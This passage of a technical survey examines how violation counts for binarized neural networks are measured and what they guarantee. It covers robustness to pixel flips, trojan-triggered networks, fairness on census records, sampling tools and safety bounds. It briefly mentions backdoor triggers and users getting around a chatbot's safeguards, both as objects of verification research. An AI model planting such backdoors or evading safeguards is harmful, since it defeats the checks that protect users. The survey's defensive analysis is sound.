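| 200-100-100 | 88% | 13.15% | 16.03% (29) | 21.17% (26) | 38.70% (13) |

The last three columns cover inputs with exactly three, four or five flips, although the property is defined for "at most k" flips. One can tell because the first network's published count of 26,631 violations at three flips is 16.47% of 161,700, the number of ways to choose three pixels out of 100.

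Changing at most two pixels out of 100 is enough to change the label in 10 to 16% of cases. Some of these changes may correct a wrong label. The networks' test accuracies are 76 to 88%, so they probably mislabelled a few of the 30 unperturbed images, and for those images a change to the correct label also counts as a violation.

Baluta and colleagues conclude that the 100 network has the fewest violations for up to five flips. This is true of the total because the network has the lowest rate at exactly five flips, and about 95% of all inputs within five flips have exactly five. The 100-50 network has lower rates than the 100 network in the other three columns. The totals are close, at 17.5 million for the 100 network and 18.8 million for the 100-50 network, and the second figure includes an average over only 26 images.

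They also point out that the most accurate network, 200-100-100, has the most violations. Its rate rises by 17.5 percentage points between four and five flips, while the other networks' rates rise by 4 to 8 points. Part of that jump probably comes from averaging over only 13 images at five flips, compared with 26 at four. Depending on the 17 missing images, the five-flip average over all 30 could be from 17% to 73%. At up to two flips, where every run finished, this network has the second-highest rate.

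### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds altered inputs, with their correct labels, to the training data. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa had suggested that plain BNNs might be more robust than BNNs trained this way, and Baluta and colleagues tested the idea with NPAQ.

They altered up to two pixels per image, using the gradient of the network's error to choose which ones. Their first defence creates all the altered images before retraining starts. The second creates new ones during retraining and replaces half of each batch with them. They saved each network after one and five epochs (passes through the training data), which gave 16 hardened networks. The table shows the average number of violations among the 5,051 inputs within two flips of each of the same 30 images.

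| Hidden layers | Plain | First defence, epoch 1 | First defence, epoch 5 | Second defence, epoch 1 | Second defence, epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 561 | 942 | 776 | 615 | 960 |
| 50-20 | 789 | 1,063 | 1,249 | 664 | 932 |
| 100-50 | 518 | 639 | 431 | 961 | 804 |
| 200-100-100 | 664 | 607 | 890 | 549 | 619 |

In 11 of the 16 comparisons, the hardened network has more violations than the plain one. This is weak evidence that hardening does harm. A fair coin lands heads at least 11 times out of 16 in about 10% of cases, and these comparisons are not independent, because each plain network appears in four of them. Four of the 11 come from the 100 architecture.

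The hardened networks also had more training than the plain ones. Test accuracy rose by 3 to 8 points for the 100 and 100-50 architectures, so retraining changed more than the networks' response to altered images. Isolating the effect of the defences would require comparing the hardened networks with plain networks given the same extra training.

### Counting error and the choice of images

NPAQ's guarantee can rank two networks only if their estimates differ by a factor of more than 3.24. The largest ratio between a hardened network and its plain counterpart is 961/518, or 1.86. Between architectures, the largest ratio at any number of flips is 1.74. The guarantee therefore doesn't establish any of these rankings. It is even weaker for an average over 30 images, because up to six of the 30 estimates can be expected to fall outside the tolerance.

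The actual errors are probably much smaller. *Constrained Counting and Sampling* (2018) compared ApproxMC2, an earlier version of the counter, with exact counts on other formulas. Every estimate was within the tolerance, and the typical error was about 2%, not far from the 3.7% that Yang and Meel found on NPAQ's own benchmark. If errors of this size partly cancel over 30 images, they are unlikely to reverse even the closest of the 16 comparisons, 664 against 619. Anyone who has the trained networks could check this by testing all 5,051 inputs around each image.

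The choice of images is a more serious problem, because rates vary widely from one image to the next. When Yang and colleagues reran the 960 robustness formulas, 125 of them had no violations. Zhang and colleagues found a similar spread with exact counts on their own networks. The published NPAQ tables contain only averages, so readers cannot calculate how much the results would change with a different set of 30 images.

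A rough calculation suggests that they could change a lot. The plain 100 and 100-50 networks average 561 and 518 violations within two flips, a difference of 1,290 inputs over 30 images. A single image on which the two networks' rates differ by 26 percentage points would account for all of it. The largest gap in the table, 961 against 518, is harder to explain this way because it adds up to 13,290 inputs, more than all the inputs around two images.

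### Trojan triggers in test images and in all images

Researchers normally evaluate a trojan attack by stamping the trigger on test images and measuring the share that get the attacker's target label. Baluta and colleagues compared this success rate with the share of target labels among *all* possible inputs that carry the trigger. The trigger fixes four of the 100 pixels, so 2^96 inputs carry it.

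They used 20 trojaned networks, one for each combination of the four architectures and five target digits (0, 1, 4, 5 and 9). They saved each network after 1, 10 and 30 epochs of the attack. NPAQ finished 55 of the 60 counts, and the five timeouts were all on the 200-100-100 architecture. These are some of the results:

| Hidden layers | Target digit | Epoch | Success on test images | Share of all inputs with the trigger |
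|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 74.20% | 70.31% |
| 100 | 9 | 30 | 77.70% | 0.19% |
| 100-50 | 5 | 30 | 79.23% | 18.75% |
| 200-100-100 | 4 | 30 | 82.47% | 0.82% |
| 200-100-100 | 5 | 30 | 11.96% | 25.39% |

For each of the 20 networks, they then picked the snapshot with the highest share over all inputs. That snapshot also had the highest test success in only 10 cases. Random picks among the three snapshots would match in 6 or 7 cases on average, and in 10 or more cases about 9% of the time. Success on test images is therefore a poor guide to which snapshot responds most widely to the trigger.

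The figure of 10 out of 20 is uncertain because counting errors can change which snapshot has the highest share. The highest share is more than 3.24 times that of the snapshot with the best test success in only three of the 10 disagreements, all with 9 as the target digit. In one of the 10 matches, NPAQ had finished only one snapshot, so there was nothing to compare it with.

The gap between the two measures is much better supported. Success on test images is known exactly, so only the share over all inputs has a counting error, and the relevant factor is 1.8. Test success is more than 1.8 times the estimated share in 45 of the 55 finished snapshots. The gap is largest for the 100 network with target digit 9, where test success is about 400 times the estimated share.

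The published table has no counts for clean networks, so it is unclear how much of the share is due to the trigger. A network that spread its labels evenly over the ten digits would give each digit 10% of the inputs. In 32 of the 55 snapshots, the target digit gets less than that.

The 200-100-100 network with target digit 5 illustrates the problem. The attack succeeds on only 8 to 12% of test images at the three stages, and about one test image in ten shows a 5 anyway, so the trigger has little or no effect on test images. But the network labels 14 to 25% of all inputs with the trigger as 5. Nearly all of those inputs look like random noise, which the network probably tends to label as 5 with or without the trigger.

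### Changing one attribute of a person

The fairness study uses the Adult dataset of 48,842 census records. The networks predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Baluta and colleagues changed only one attribute at a time and counted how often the prediction stays the same, rises or falls over all possible records. With three outcomes for each of four networks and three attributes, there are 36 counts. The results are percentages, and the last column is the sum of the three before it.

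| Change | Hidden layers | Same | Higher | Lower | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married to divorced | 100 | 89.22 | 0.00 | 10.78 | 100.00 |
| | 50-20 | 76.59 | 4.09 | 20.07 | 100.75 |
| | 100-50 | 72.50 | 4.37 | 21.93 | 98.80 |
| | 200-100-100 | 81.79 | 3.81 | 13.75 | 99.35 |
| Female to male | 100 | 89.17 | 9.13 | 2.07 | 100.37 |
| | 50-20 | 74.94 | 18.69 | 6.58 | 100.21 |
| | 100-50 | 80.04 | 9.34 | 12.11 | 101.49 |
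| | 200-100-100 | 83.86 | 5.84 | 10.19 | 99.89 |
| White to Black | 100 | 84.87 | 5.57 | 9.16 | 99.60 |
| | 50-20 | 79.82 | 14.34 | 8.63 | 102.79 |
| | 100-50 | 78.23 | 6.24 | 18.58 | 103.05 |
| | 200-100-100 | 82.21 | 5.84 | 10.35 | 98.40 |

The prediction changes for about 11 to 27% of records, depending on the network and the attribute. The average is 19%, so the prediction stays the same for 81%. Baluta and colleagues write that most of their models score below 81%, but only six of the twelve combinations of network and attribute do.

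Whether the predicted income rises or falls depends on the network. A change from female to male mostly raises it in the 100 and 50-20 networks and mostly lowers it in the other two. A change from white to Black mostly lowers it in three networks and raises it in the 50-20 network. Each architecture has only one network, so these differences could come from the architecture or from chance in training.

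Marital status affects predicted income in the same direction in all four networks. According to the paper's text, a change from married to divorced raises the predicted income. The table shows the opposite, if its columns mean the same for marital status as for gender and race. The paper's speed tests support the table, because they count the records for which the 50-20 network's prediction rises from low to high, and these make up about 4% of the possible records, not 20%.

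The three percentages in each row come from separate runs of NPAQ and should add up to 100, which provides a check on the counting error that the other two studies lack. The sums range from 98.40 to 103.05. Large errors could cancel in one row but are unlikely to cancel in all twelve, so the real error is probably a few per cent. This matches the comparisons with exact counts.

An error of that size reverses none of the twelve directions. Even the closest pair, 12.11 against 9.34, would keep its order if the row's entire surplus of 1.49 points came from the larger figure. The guaranteed factor of 3.24 alone is enough to confirm only five of the directions: all four for marital status and the one for gender in the 100 network.

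These are shares of all possible records, many of which describe no real person. For example, the Adult data records both a person's sex and their role in the family, such as "husband" or "wife", so changing only the sex can produce a man whose role is "wife".

### Later measurements

Nobody seems to have repeated the trojan or fairness counts on BNNs since 2019. Yang and colleagues used a benchmark that contains only the robustness formulas, and they report running times instead of violation rates. Later fairness studies mostly test real records or use other measures.

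*An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Synthesizing Binarized Neural Networks* (2023) builds BNNs from formal specifications and tests them on the same census data. It changes the sex or race in test records and measures the share of predictions that stay the same. In one case this share rose from 92.92% to 100%. That result covers only the test records, whereas a violation count of zero would cover every possible record.

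*FairLint-DL* (2026) reports that changing the protected attributes changed a conventional network's prediction for 96% of 500 sampled test records from the Adult data. The network's accuracy was 84.1%. The 96% is much higher than NPAQ's 11 to 27%, and the sampling error of about two percentage points cannot explain the gap. Much of the gap could be due to what each study changed. *FairLint-DL* treats age, race, sex and country as protected, which allows many alternative versions of each person, while NPAQ's counts compare two fixed values of one attribute.

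*FairQuant* (2024) comes closer to a count for conventional networks. It divides the input domain into parts and reports the percentages of the domain that are certified as fair, shown to be unfair, and left undecided. The unfair percentage is a lower bound on the violation rate, and 100% minus the fair percentage is an upper bound. An earlier tool, Fairify, which was not designed for such measurements, left the vast majority of the domain undecided.

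*Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) measures the severity of violations instead of their number. It first uses integer programming to look for a person whose outcome depends on protected attributes. If it finds one, it searches randomly around that person for the largest number k of clearly different outcomes that changing those attributes can produce. A network with few violations could therefore score badly if they are severe.

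For robustness, *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) introduced Provero, the sampling tool that Downing and colleagues compared with VerQ2. Provero tests the violation rate that NPAQ estimates, under the name *adversarial density*. Within an hour, it can handle large real-world networks, which are far larger than any for which anyone has published a count.

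## Size limits, exhaustive testing and random sampling

The largest binarized network for which anyone seems to have published a violation count has about 51,000 weights. The table lists the largest cases for each method. The weight counts are calculated from the layer sizes and exclude biases.

| Method | Work | Largest network | Largest region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision diagram learned from queries | Shih, Darwiche and Choi | 64 inputs, 5 hidden neurons | 83 million inputs |
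| Decision diagram built by layer, full input space | Zhang and colleagues | 36 inputs, 25 hidden neurons | 2^36 inputs |
| Decision diagram built by layer, limited flips | Zhang and colleagues | 784 inputs, four layers of 50, 47,200 weights | 319 trillion inputs |
| Sentential decision diagram | Shi and colleagues | 256 inputs, two filters and a final neuron, 22 weights | 2^256 inputs |
| Exact search (Ganak) | Yang and colleagues | 424 of 960 robustness formulas | at most 75 million inputs |
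| Approximate counting | Baluta and colleagues | 100 inputs, layers of 200, 100 and 100, 51,000 weights | 2^96 inputs |
| Approximate counting with checked certificates | Yang and colleagues | 827 of 960 robustness formulas | at most 75 million inputs |
| Symbolic execution, 8-bit values | Downing and colleagues | 22 inputs, up to 70 hidden neurons, about 2,000 weights | 3.4 billion inputs |

Yang and colleagues call the networks that earlier solvers and counters could handle "toy-sized" and name binarized vision and language models as a goal. AlexNet, an image classifier that researchers had binarized by 2016, has about 60 million parameters, nearly 1,200 times as many as the largest network in the table. The smaller original version of the language model BERT, which has also been binarized, has about 110 million, more than 2,000 times as many.

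The gap is wider than these ratios suggest. NPAQ's largest formulas have on the order of 100 clauses per parameter, so 60 million parameters would mean about six billion clauses. Convolutional layers would need more clauses per parameter, because they apply the same weights at many positions and each position needs its own clauses. The inputs are also larger, since a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 1.2 million bits and the shrunken digits in NPAQ's experiments have 100.

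### What makes a count expensive

The number of weights is a poor predictor of how much time and memory a count needs. At six flips, decision diagrams took minutes for a dense network with 30,520 weights, but ran out of memory for one with 11,000 weights and a first layer more than three times as wide. Depth seems to matter less than width, at least for decision diagrams.

The size of a region does not determine how hard it is to count either. On its deepest architecture, NPAQ finished 13 of 30 counts over the 75 million inputs at exactly five bit flips. It finished 10 of 15 counts over the 2^96 inputs that carry a trojan trigger, a region about 10^21 times larger. A trigger only fixes four input bits, whereas a limit on flips constrains all 100 bits together, which is probably harder for the solver.

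Extra bits per value make the region grow quickly. In the largest experiment of Downing and colleagues, 11 voice measurements could vary. The published region sizes are products of sevens and eights. One is 2,951,578,112, or 7⁸ × 8³, so eight measurements could take seven values each and three could take eight. One more fractional bit would roughly double each measurement's choices and make the region about 2,000 times larger. At the same violation rate, the 374 violations in that region would become about 770,000, and VerQ2 would have to list them one at a time.

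### Training networks that are easier to analyze

If dense connections are a major reason verification is slow, one remedy is to train networks with fewer connections. Jia and Rinard did this, as did Narodytska and colleagues in *In Search for a SAT-Friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture* (2020). Yang and colleagues cite both as attempts to speed up verification through sparsity.

A weight of 0 removes a connection, which makes the neuron's encoding smaller. For a neuron that outputs 1 when at least 50 of its 100 literals are true, a sequential counter needs about 5,000 helper variables and a decision diagram needs up to 2,552 nodes. If training leaves ten connections and a threshold of five, the same constructions need about 50 helper variables and 32 nodes. Sparse neurons also share fewer inputs with each other, so a model counter is more likely to split the formula into independent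 parts.

Low thresholds also help, because a neuron that needs three true literals has a fixed output once three are true, whatever its other inputs are. Jia and Rinard therefore penalized high thresholds, though this reduced accuracy somewhat. Their method sped up answers to yes/no questions, but the SAT-friendly architecture of 2020 also sped up answers to probabilistic questions, which require counting.

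This approach helps only developers who can choose how to train the network. Retraining a finished dense network to make it sparse does not help an auditor, because a count for the retrained network does not apply to the original.

### Running the network on every input

For a small region, one can run the network on every input instead of using a formula. Binarized networks run very fast because a processor can store 64 values in one machine word, compare them with 64 weights in one instruction and count the matches in another. The largest network in NPAQ's benchmark needs about 1,000 such comparisons per input, which should take on the order of a microsecond on one core.

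The next table applies this estimate to the robustness benchmark, whose images have 100 bits.

| Flips | Inputs in the region | Formulas | Estimated time per formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 2 | 5,051 | 600 | 5 milliseconds |
| exactly 3 | 161,700 | 120 | 0.2 seconds |
| exactly 4 | 3,921,225 | 120 | 4 seconds |
| exactly 5 | 75,287,520 | 120 | 75 seconds |

The 600 formulas that allow up to two flips include the 480 for adversarially trained networks. Testing every input for every formula would give exact counts and take 9.5 billion runs, or less than three hours on one core.

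Yang and colleagues used the same benchmark in 2025. They don't list the regions, but they cite Baluta and colleagues and describe the "full 960 instances", which matches the original 1,056 formulas minus the 60 on trojans and the 36 on fairness. Their fastest counter did not finish 92 of the 960 within the limit of 5,000 seconds each. Exhaustive testing would finish every formula within that limit even if each run of the network took 60 microseconds.

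Baluta and colleagues' benchmark uses regions of bit flips small enough to check one input at a time, although they write that such regions are too large for this. For 100-bit images, exhaustive testing becomes impractical at around ten flips, where checking all 17 trillion inputs would take about 200 days. The benchmark is still useful for comparing the counters' speed, and exhaustive testing could supply exact counts for checking their estimates, but the benchmark provides no evidence that counters outperform simply running the network.

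Exhaustive testing is impractical in other experiments. Testing all 319 trillion images within six flips of a 784-pixel image would take years on one core, while Zhang and colleagues built the diagrams for one of their networks in about four minutes on average. NPAQ's trojan and fairness regions are also far too large to test exhaustively, so the competing method for them is random sampling.

### How many random inputs are enough

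To estimate a violation rate p by sampling, one runs the network on N random inputs from the region and takes the share of violations as the estimate. Chernoff bounds limit the chance of a large error. In the form used in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, the chance that the estimate is too low by at least η is at most

exp(−N·η² / 2p)

and the chance that it is too high by at least η is at most

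exp(−N·η² / 3p)

NPAQ's default guarantee allows an error of a factor of 1.8 in at most 20% of runs. An estimate that is too low by this factor is off by 0.444p, and one that is too high is off by 0.8p. Substituting these values gives

exp(−0.099·Np) + exp(−0.213·Np) ≤ 0.2

which holds when Np is at least about 17.6. The sample therefore has to be large enough to contain about 18 violations on average.

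| True violation rate | Random inputs needed |
|---|---|
| 22% | 80 |
| 1% | 1,760 |
| 0.15% | 11,700 |
| one in a million | 17.6 million |
| 2^(−60) | 2 × 10¹⁹ |

The bound is cautious. At a rate of 22%, 80 random inputs miss the tolerance only about 1% of the time.

A rate of 22% is typical of the published results. Baluta and colleagues report 123 rates for robustness, trojans and fairness, of which one is zero and the rest are at least 0.15%. Sampling would have matched NPAQ's guarantee for each of the 122 nonzero rates in a fraction of a second.

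NPAQ took 8.79 hours to estimate, to within 10%, how often a change of marital status raises the predicted income in one network. The rate is about 4%. Testing a million random records would take seconds and give a much more precise estimate, with a standard error of about 0.5% of that rate.

### What counting adds

Baluta and colleagues argue that sampling gives a sound relative estimate only if violations are common enough, and the analyst does not know in advance whether they are. NPAQ's guarantee holds at any violation rate.

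Stopping rules solve part of this problem by drawing inputs until a set number of violations has turned up, rather than fixing N in advance. Stopping at the sixth violation, after n draws, and estimating the rate as 6/n meets NPAQ's default guarantee. When violations are rare, the estimate falls outside the tolerance about 16% of the time. The rule takes 6/p draws on average, so it needs more draws when violations are rarer, but p doesn't have to be known beforehand.

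But if there are no violations, the procedure never stops. The analyst eventually has to give up and report an upper limit instead. If N random inputs contain no violation, the rate is below

ln(100) / N

with 99% confidence. To establish a rate below one in a million, one therefore needs about 4.6 million inputs without a violation. No sample smaller than the region can prove that the rate is zero, whereas an exact count of zero does.

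This difference matters for the one published rate below 0.1%. In the network with a single layer of 100 neurons, a change from married to divorced raises the predicted income for 0.00% of possible records. The count behind this figure could be zero, or it could be in the trillions and still round to 0.00%, because there are around 10¹⁸ possible records. The table doesn't show which is the case, although NPAQ's output would.

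Sampling could not prove the 125 zero counts in the robustness benchmark either, but exhaustive testing could, because the regions are small.

The case for counting is strongest when violations are very rare and the region is very large. Suppose a region leaves 96 binary pixels free, and the network violates the property only when 60 of them have particular values. Then 2^36 inputs are violations, a rate of 2^(−60). At a million random inputs per second, finding the first would take about 36,000 years on average. An approximate counter could use about 30 parity constraints to reduce the 2^36 violations to a few dozen, provided its SAT solver could find them. Solvers remain largely untested on such rare violations in real networks, since nearly all published rates for large regions are far higher.

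Baluta and colleagues also argue that sampling would need on the order of √(2^n) inputs to test whether two networks with n input bits are similar. That figure applies to comparing the distributions of the two networks' outputs in a classical testing model. Estimating their own measure of difference, the share of inputs on which the two networks disagree, requires fewer samples. Each sample involves running both networks on the same random input and checking whether the labels differ, so the sample sizes in the table apply.

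### Provero

Provero, the sampling tool from *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, takes a threshold θ for the violation rate, a margin η and an error probability δ. If the rate is at most θ, the tool returns "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ. If the rate is above θ + η, it returns "no" with at least that probability. For rates in between, it may return either.

The simplest test with this guarantee draws a fixed number of inputs. With a threshold of 10%, a margin of 0.1 percentage points and δ = 0.01, the paper's version needs 55 million inputs. This is wasteful if the true rate is, for example, 30%, because a small sample is enough to show that the rate is well above 10%.

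Provero therefore starts with easier tests. To distinguish rates of at most θ₁ from rates above θ₂, it draws

N = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² / (θ₂ − θ₁)² · ln(1/δ)

inputs. Distinguishing 15% from 25% takes about 870 inputs, and distinguishing 10% from 10.1% takes about 4.6 million. The tool begins with wide intervals on both sides of the threshold and halves them until one test gives a clear answer. It divides δ among all the tests it might run, so the chance of a wrong answer stays within δ overall. In the example with a true rate of 30%, it needs 4,246 inputs.

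The savings are smaller when violations are rare. For small image classifiers, the paper uses θ = 0.01%, η = 0.1% and δ = 1%, and reports a median of 83,121 inputs. The sample sizes of all the tests that Provero can run at these settings add up to the same number. At least half of the runs therefore went through every test, because no earlier one settled the answer.

The paper compares its average of 80,424 inputs with 55 million for the fixed-size test and reports a 687-fold saving. The fixed-size test is a weak baseline because Hoeffding's inequality, another standard bound, gives the same guarantee with 9.2 million inputs. Against that number, the saving is about 115-fold.

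Provero only has to run the network, so the experiments could cover 38 networks with up to almost 50 million hidden units. On the five largest, which were trained on ImageNet photographs, it gave a clear answer in more than 98% of cases within a limit of 2,000 seconds per image. NPAQ could not process any of the 38, because none is binarized.

ERAN, a yes/no verifier, timed out on the five largest networks. On the smaller ones, it was inconclusive for more than half of the inputs once the allowed change per pixel exceeded 0.05, while Provero returned an answer in over 95% of the cases. However, a region for which Provero returns "yes" can still contain violations, up to a fraction θ + η of the region, while ERAN confirms robustness only if there are none.

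The tool can also search for the largest perturbation at which the violation rate stays below 0.1%, which the paper calls *adversarial hardness*. Across the networks, the correlation between adversarial hardness and the smallest perturbation an attack needs averages 0.86 for one standard attack and 0.84 for another. Each correlation uses only 25 images, but the results suggest that sampling can help rank networks by how easily an attacker can fool them.

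### Counting with a yes/no verifier

Marzari and colleagues count violations by calling an ordinary verifier many times. Their exact algorithm first checks whether the region contains a violation. If not, the count for the region is zero. Otherwise, it negates the property and checks whether the region contains an input that satisfies the original property. If there is none, every input in the region is a violation. If the region contains both kinds of input, the algorithm cuts it in half and repeats the two checks on each half.

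The result is exact if the verifier is sound and complete. A verifier that sometimes fails to rule out a violation can make the count too high. The method works with any verifier, including those for quantized networks, but the number of pieces grows quickly when violations are scattered across many inputs. Marzari and colleagues report that the method does not scale even to moderately large networks.

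Their approximate algorithm, CountingProVe, reduces the region at random until the exact algorithm can finish:

1. Try an exact count with a time limit.
2. If it runs out of time, sample some violations and choose an input variable. Cut the region at the median value of that variable among the violations, so that about half of them lie on each side.
3. Toss a coin to choose one side, discard the other, and return to step 1.
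4. When an exact count finishes after s cuts, multiply it by 2^s, then divide by 2^β as a safety margin.

The program repeats this t times and reports the smallest result as a lower bound on the violation rate.

Markov's inequality shows why this bound is reliable. Each coin toss halves the expected number of violations, wherever the cut lies, so multiplying the number left after s tosses by 2^s gives an estimate whose expected value is the true count. Such an estimate exceeds the true count by a factor of 2^β or more with probability at most 2^(−β). The smallest of t results is that high only if all of them are, which has probability at most 2^(−βt). With β = 1 and seven repetitions, this probability is below 1%. With β = 0.1, the same guarantee takes 70 repetitions, but the safety margin lowers each result by only 7% instead of 50%.

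Unlike ApproxMC, CountingProVe gives no guarantee on how far its result may fall below the true value. Its cuts keep neighbouring inputs together, whereas ApproxMC's random parity constraints separate them. If most violations lie in one cluster that the sampled points missed, a single random choice of which side of a cut to keep can discard nearly all of them, and the bound will be valid but much too low. An upper bound requires a second run with the property negated, which gives a lower bound on the share of inputs that are not violations.

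Corsi and Farinelli had worked on CountingProVe. They and other colleagues studied violation rates for networks with continuous inputs again in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

### Sampling rare violations

Rare-event methods are designed to find violations that ordinary sampling would almost never find. Webb and colleagues applied one of these methods, multilevel splitting, to neural networks in 2019.

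Multilevel splitting needs a score that measures how close an input is to violating the property. For a classifier, this can be the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class, which is positive when the network makes a mistake. The method starts with random inputs, keeps the tenth with the highest scores, and makes small random changes to copies of them, rejecting any change that takes a score below the lowest one kept. It then repeats the process with the new inputs. If it takes 18 rounds to reach violations, the estimated violation rate is 10^(−18), close to the 2^(−60) of the earlier example. With a thousand inputs per round and a hundred changes to each, the method runs the network about two million times.

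Baluta and colleagues and the Provero paper both object that Webb and colleagues' method gives no guarantee for a finite number of runs. Its estimate depends on the random changes spreading the inputs properly over each level, which is hard to confirm.

In the example with 60 pixels, the method can miss every violation. If the network behaves normally until all 60 pixels match, an input with 59 matching pixels may score no higher than one with 30, so the scores don't lead towards the violations. A SAT solver works from the weights instead of the scores, so it could still find these inputs. An approximate counter that uses the solver would keep its guarantee if the solver finished.

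## What a violation rate guarantees about safety

Since almost every trained network has some violation, Yang and colleagues call queries that ask only whether one exists "potentially uninformative". Baluta and colleagues note that designers usually claim only that a network behaves correctly with high probability. A single violation doesn't refute such a claim, but a high violation rate can. Rates can also be used to rank two networks that both have violations. If inputs are drawn uniformly at random, the rate is the probability that the network violates the property.

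Real inputs are rarely uniform, and some of them come from people who are looking for violations.

### When inputs in use are not uniform

Let U(x) be the probability of input x under the uniform distribution over the region, and D(x) its probability in use. Suppose that no input is more than M times as likely in use as under the uniform distribution, so D(x) ≤ M · U(x). Adding this up over all violating inputs gives

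probability of a violation in use ≤ M · violation rate

With M = 10 and a rate of one in a million, at most one use in 100,000 fails on average.

M can be enormous for images. Suppose the inputs are 100-bit images and users draw evenly from 2^40 of them. Each of these has a probability of 2^(−40) in use and 2^(−100) under the uniform distribution, so M is 2^60. A violation rate of 2^(−60) corresponds to 2^40 violations, enough to cover every image in use, so only lower rates give a bound below 100%. To guarantee at most one failure per million uses, the rate must be about 2^(−80) or less, which allows roughly a million violations among all 2^100 images. The lowest nonzero rate that Baluta and colleagues report is 0.15%, about 10¹⁵ times too high to give a bound below 100%.

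The bound is pessimistic, but violations can concentrate on the inputs that matter. In one of NPAQ's trojaned networks, the trigger worked on 78% of test images but on only 0.19% of all inputs that carry it, so M is at least 400 in that case. Conversely, a network can mislabel nearly all random noise and still label every real digit correctly.

Rates are more useful when a known random process produces the inputs. Suppose a faulty sensor flips each of 100 pixels independently with a probability of 1%. It produces one flip in 37% of images, two flips in 18% and three or more in 8%. Suppose also that a network mislabels 20% of the images exactly two flips away from the original and none that are closer. Its violation rate within two flips is 19.6%, because 98% of the images in that region have exactly two flips. But only 3.7% of the images the sensor produces have two flips and are mislabeled.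 The analyst can correct for this by counting the violations separately for each number of flips and weighting each rate by how often the sensor produces that number.

### Weighted counting

Weighted counting accounts for the input distribution by giving each input a weight equal to the product of its bits' weights. It can represent the faulty sensor exactly by giving each pixel a weight of 0.99 for its original value and 0.01 for the other. The weighted count over all 2^100 images is then the probability that the sensor causes a violation.

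Handwritten digits are harder to describe. An analyst could set each pixel's weight to the share of real digits in which it is black. Images drawn from these weights would look like speckled clouds because the weights ignore correlations between pixels.

Extra variables can express correlations. Suppose x₂ has the same value as x₁ 90% of the time. Add a variable c with weight 0.9 and the constraint

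x₂ ↔ (x₁ ↔ c)

Suppose x₁ has a weight of 0.5 for either value, and a variable c has a weight of 0.9 for true and 0.1 for false. If c is true, x₂ equals x₁, and otherwise it differs. Since x₁ and c determine x₂, x₂ needs no weight of its own. The pairs 00 and 11 then have a probability of 0.45 each, and 01 and 10 have 0.05 each. If the violations are the inputs with x₁ ≠ x₂, the uniform rate is 50% and the weighted rate is 10%.

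The general form of this construction is a Bayesian network, in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on its "parent" variables. A pixel with four parents needs 16 probabilities, so a 10 × 10 image needs about 1,600. Even then, the model describes how ink clumps but not what distinguishes a 7 from other digits. *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* notes that exact inference in Bayesian networks is #P-complete, so including the distribution can make the formula's solutions much harder to count.

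One could instead add to the formula a second neural network that turns random bits into realistic images, and count the bit settings that lead to a violation. The counter then has to handle both networks at once.

Any model of the input distribution will contain errors. The earlier bound still applies if the model replaces the uniform distribution and M is the largest factor by which the model underestimates an input's probability. A good model can make M much smaller, but data cannot confirm the value of M for inputs that occur once in a billion uses.

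### Attackers and repeated use

An attacker can find violations however rare they are. In the example where 60 pixels must have particular values, a random input is a violation once in 2^60 tries, but whoever planted that pattern can produce one on the first try. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) reports that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though it had gone through months of detailed evaluation.

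Only a count of zero rules out a successful attack, and only inside the region counted. A count of zero within two flips does not rule out an attack that uses three. A yes/no verifier can also establish that the region contains no violations, so a counter has no advantage here. ApproxMC's result of zero is as strong as a verifier's because the program searches for solutions before it draws any random constraints. If its solver is correct, a result of zero means there is no violation, whatever the value of δ.

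A count above zero measures only how long it would take to find a violation by guessing at random. At a violation rate of 11%, which is typical of NPAQ's robustness results, an attacker who tries random changes needs about nine attempts on average.

Rare failures also add up without any attacker. If each use fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is

1 − (1 − p)^n

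If each use fails independently with a probability of one in a million, a million uses have a 63% chance of at least one failure. Lowering that chance to 1% requires a failure probability of about one in 100 million per use. Even if the uses are not independent, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is at most n · p, where p is the failure probability per use.

The expected number of failures is also n · p. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this product to estimate how many incidents a language model will cause at a given volume of queries. The paper calls it a first-order approximation that assumes independent queries and does not model adaptive or adversarial behaviour. The expected number is n · p even when queries are dependent, provided p stays the same, but p rises once users learn which inputs cause failures.

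### Images and harms outside the count

Robustness counts cover only inputs near the chosen images. Suppose an analyst picks 30 images at random and proves that none has a violation within two flips. With 95% confidence, at most 9.5% of images of that kind have a violation within that distance. The 30 counts are exact, but the conclusion about other images is an estimate from a small sample.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports an experiment in which a second model reworded harmful queries 25 times without changing their meaning. The tested language model's probability of giving a harmful answer shifted by several orders of magnitude, so the rate for one wording is a poor guide to the model's behaviour on others.

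The property can also fail to capture the harm it is meant to prevent. A network that labels every image as a 3 never violates "the label does not change within k flips", but it is useless. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable proxy for harm can stop tracking the harm once somebody optimizes for it. A developer who trains for a low violation count would be optimizing for such a proxy.

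Most counted properties relate a network's inputs to its outputs, but harm also depends on how those outputs are used. For example, a wrong diagnosis does less damage if the doctor repeats the test. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that guarantees about outcomes also need a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.

### Exact counts, estimates and samples

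Results about violation rates come in three strengths.

| Result | What it establishes | What a result of zero means |
|---|---|---|
| Exact count | the number of violations | the region has no violations |
| (ε, δ) estimate | the number within a factor of 1 + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ | with ApproxMC, the region has no violations |
| Sampled estimate | the rate within a chosen margin, with a chosen confidence | the rate is probably below a limit that depends on the sample size |

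The results in all three rows depend on correct software and a correct description of the network, and a certificate covers only the counting.

A safety argument should use the upper end of an estimate. If r is an estimated rate, the bound on failures in use becomes M · (1 + ε) · r. NPAQ's default δ of 0.2 is too high for this purpose, but the newer analysis of ApproxMC makes a much smaller δ practical.

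### Most perturbations or all of them

The dispute over violation rates predates most of the counting tools and also concerns conventional networks. Advocates of *probabilistic robustness* want a network to withstand most perturbations of an input, rather than all of them as worst-case robustness requires.

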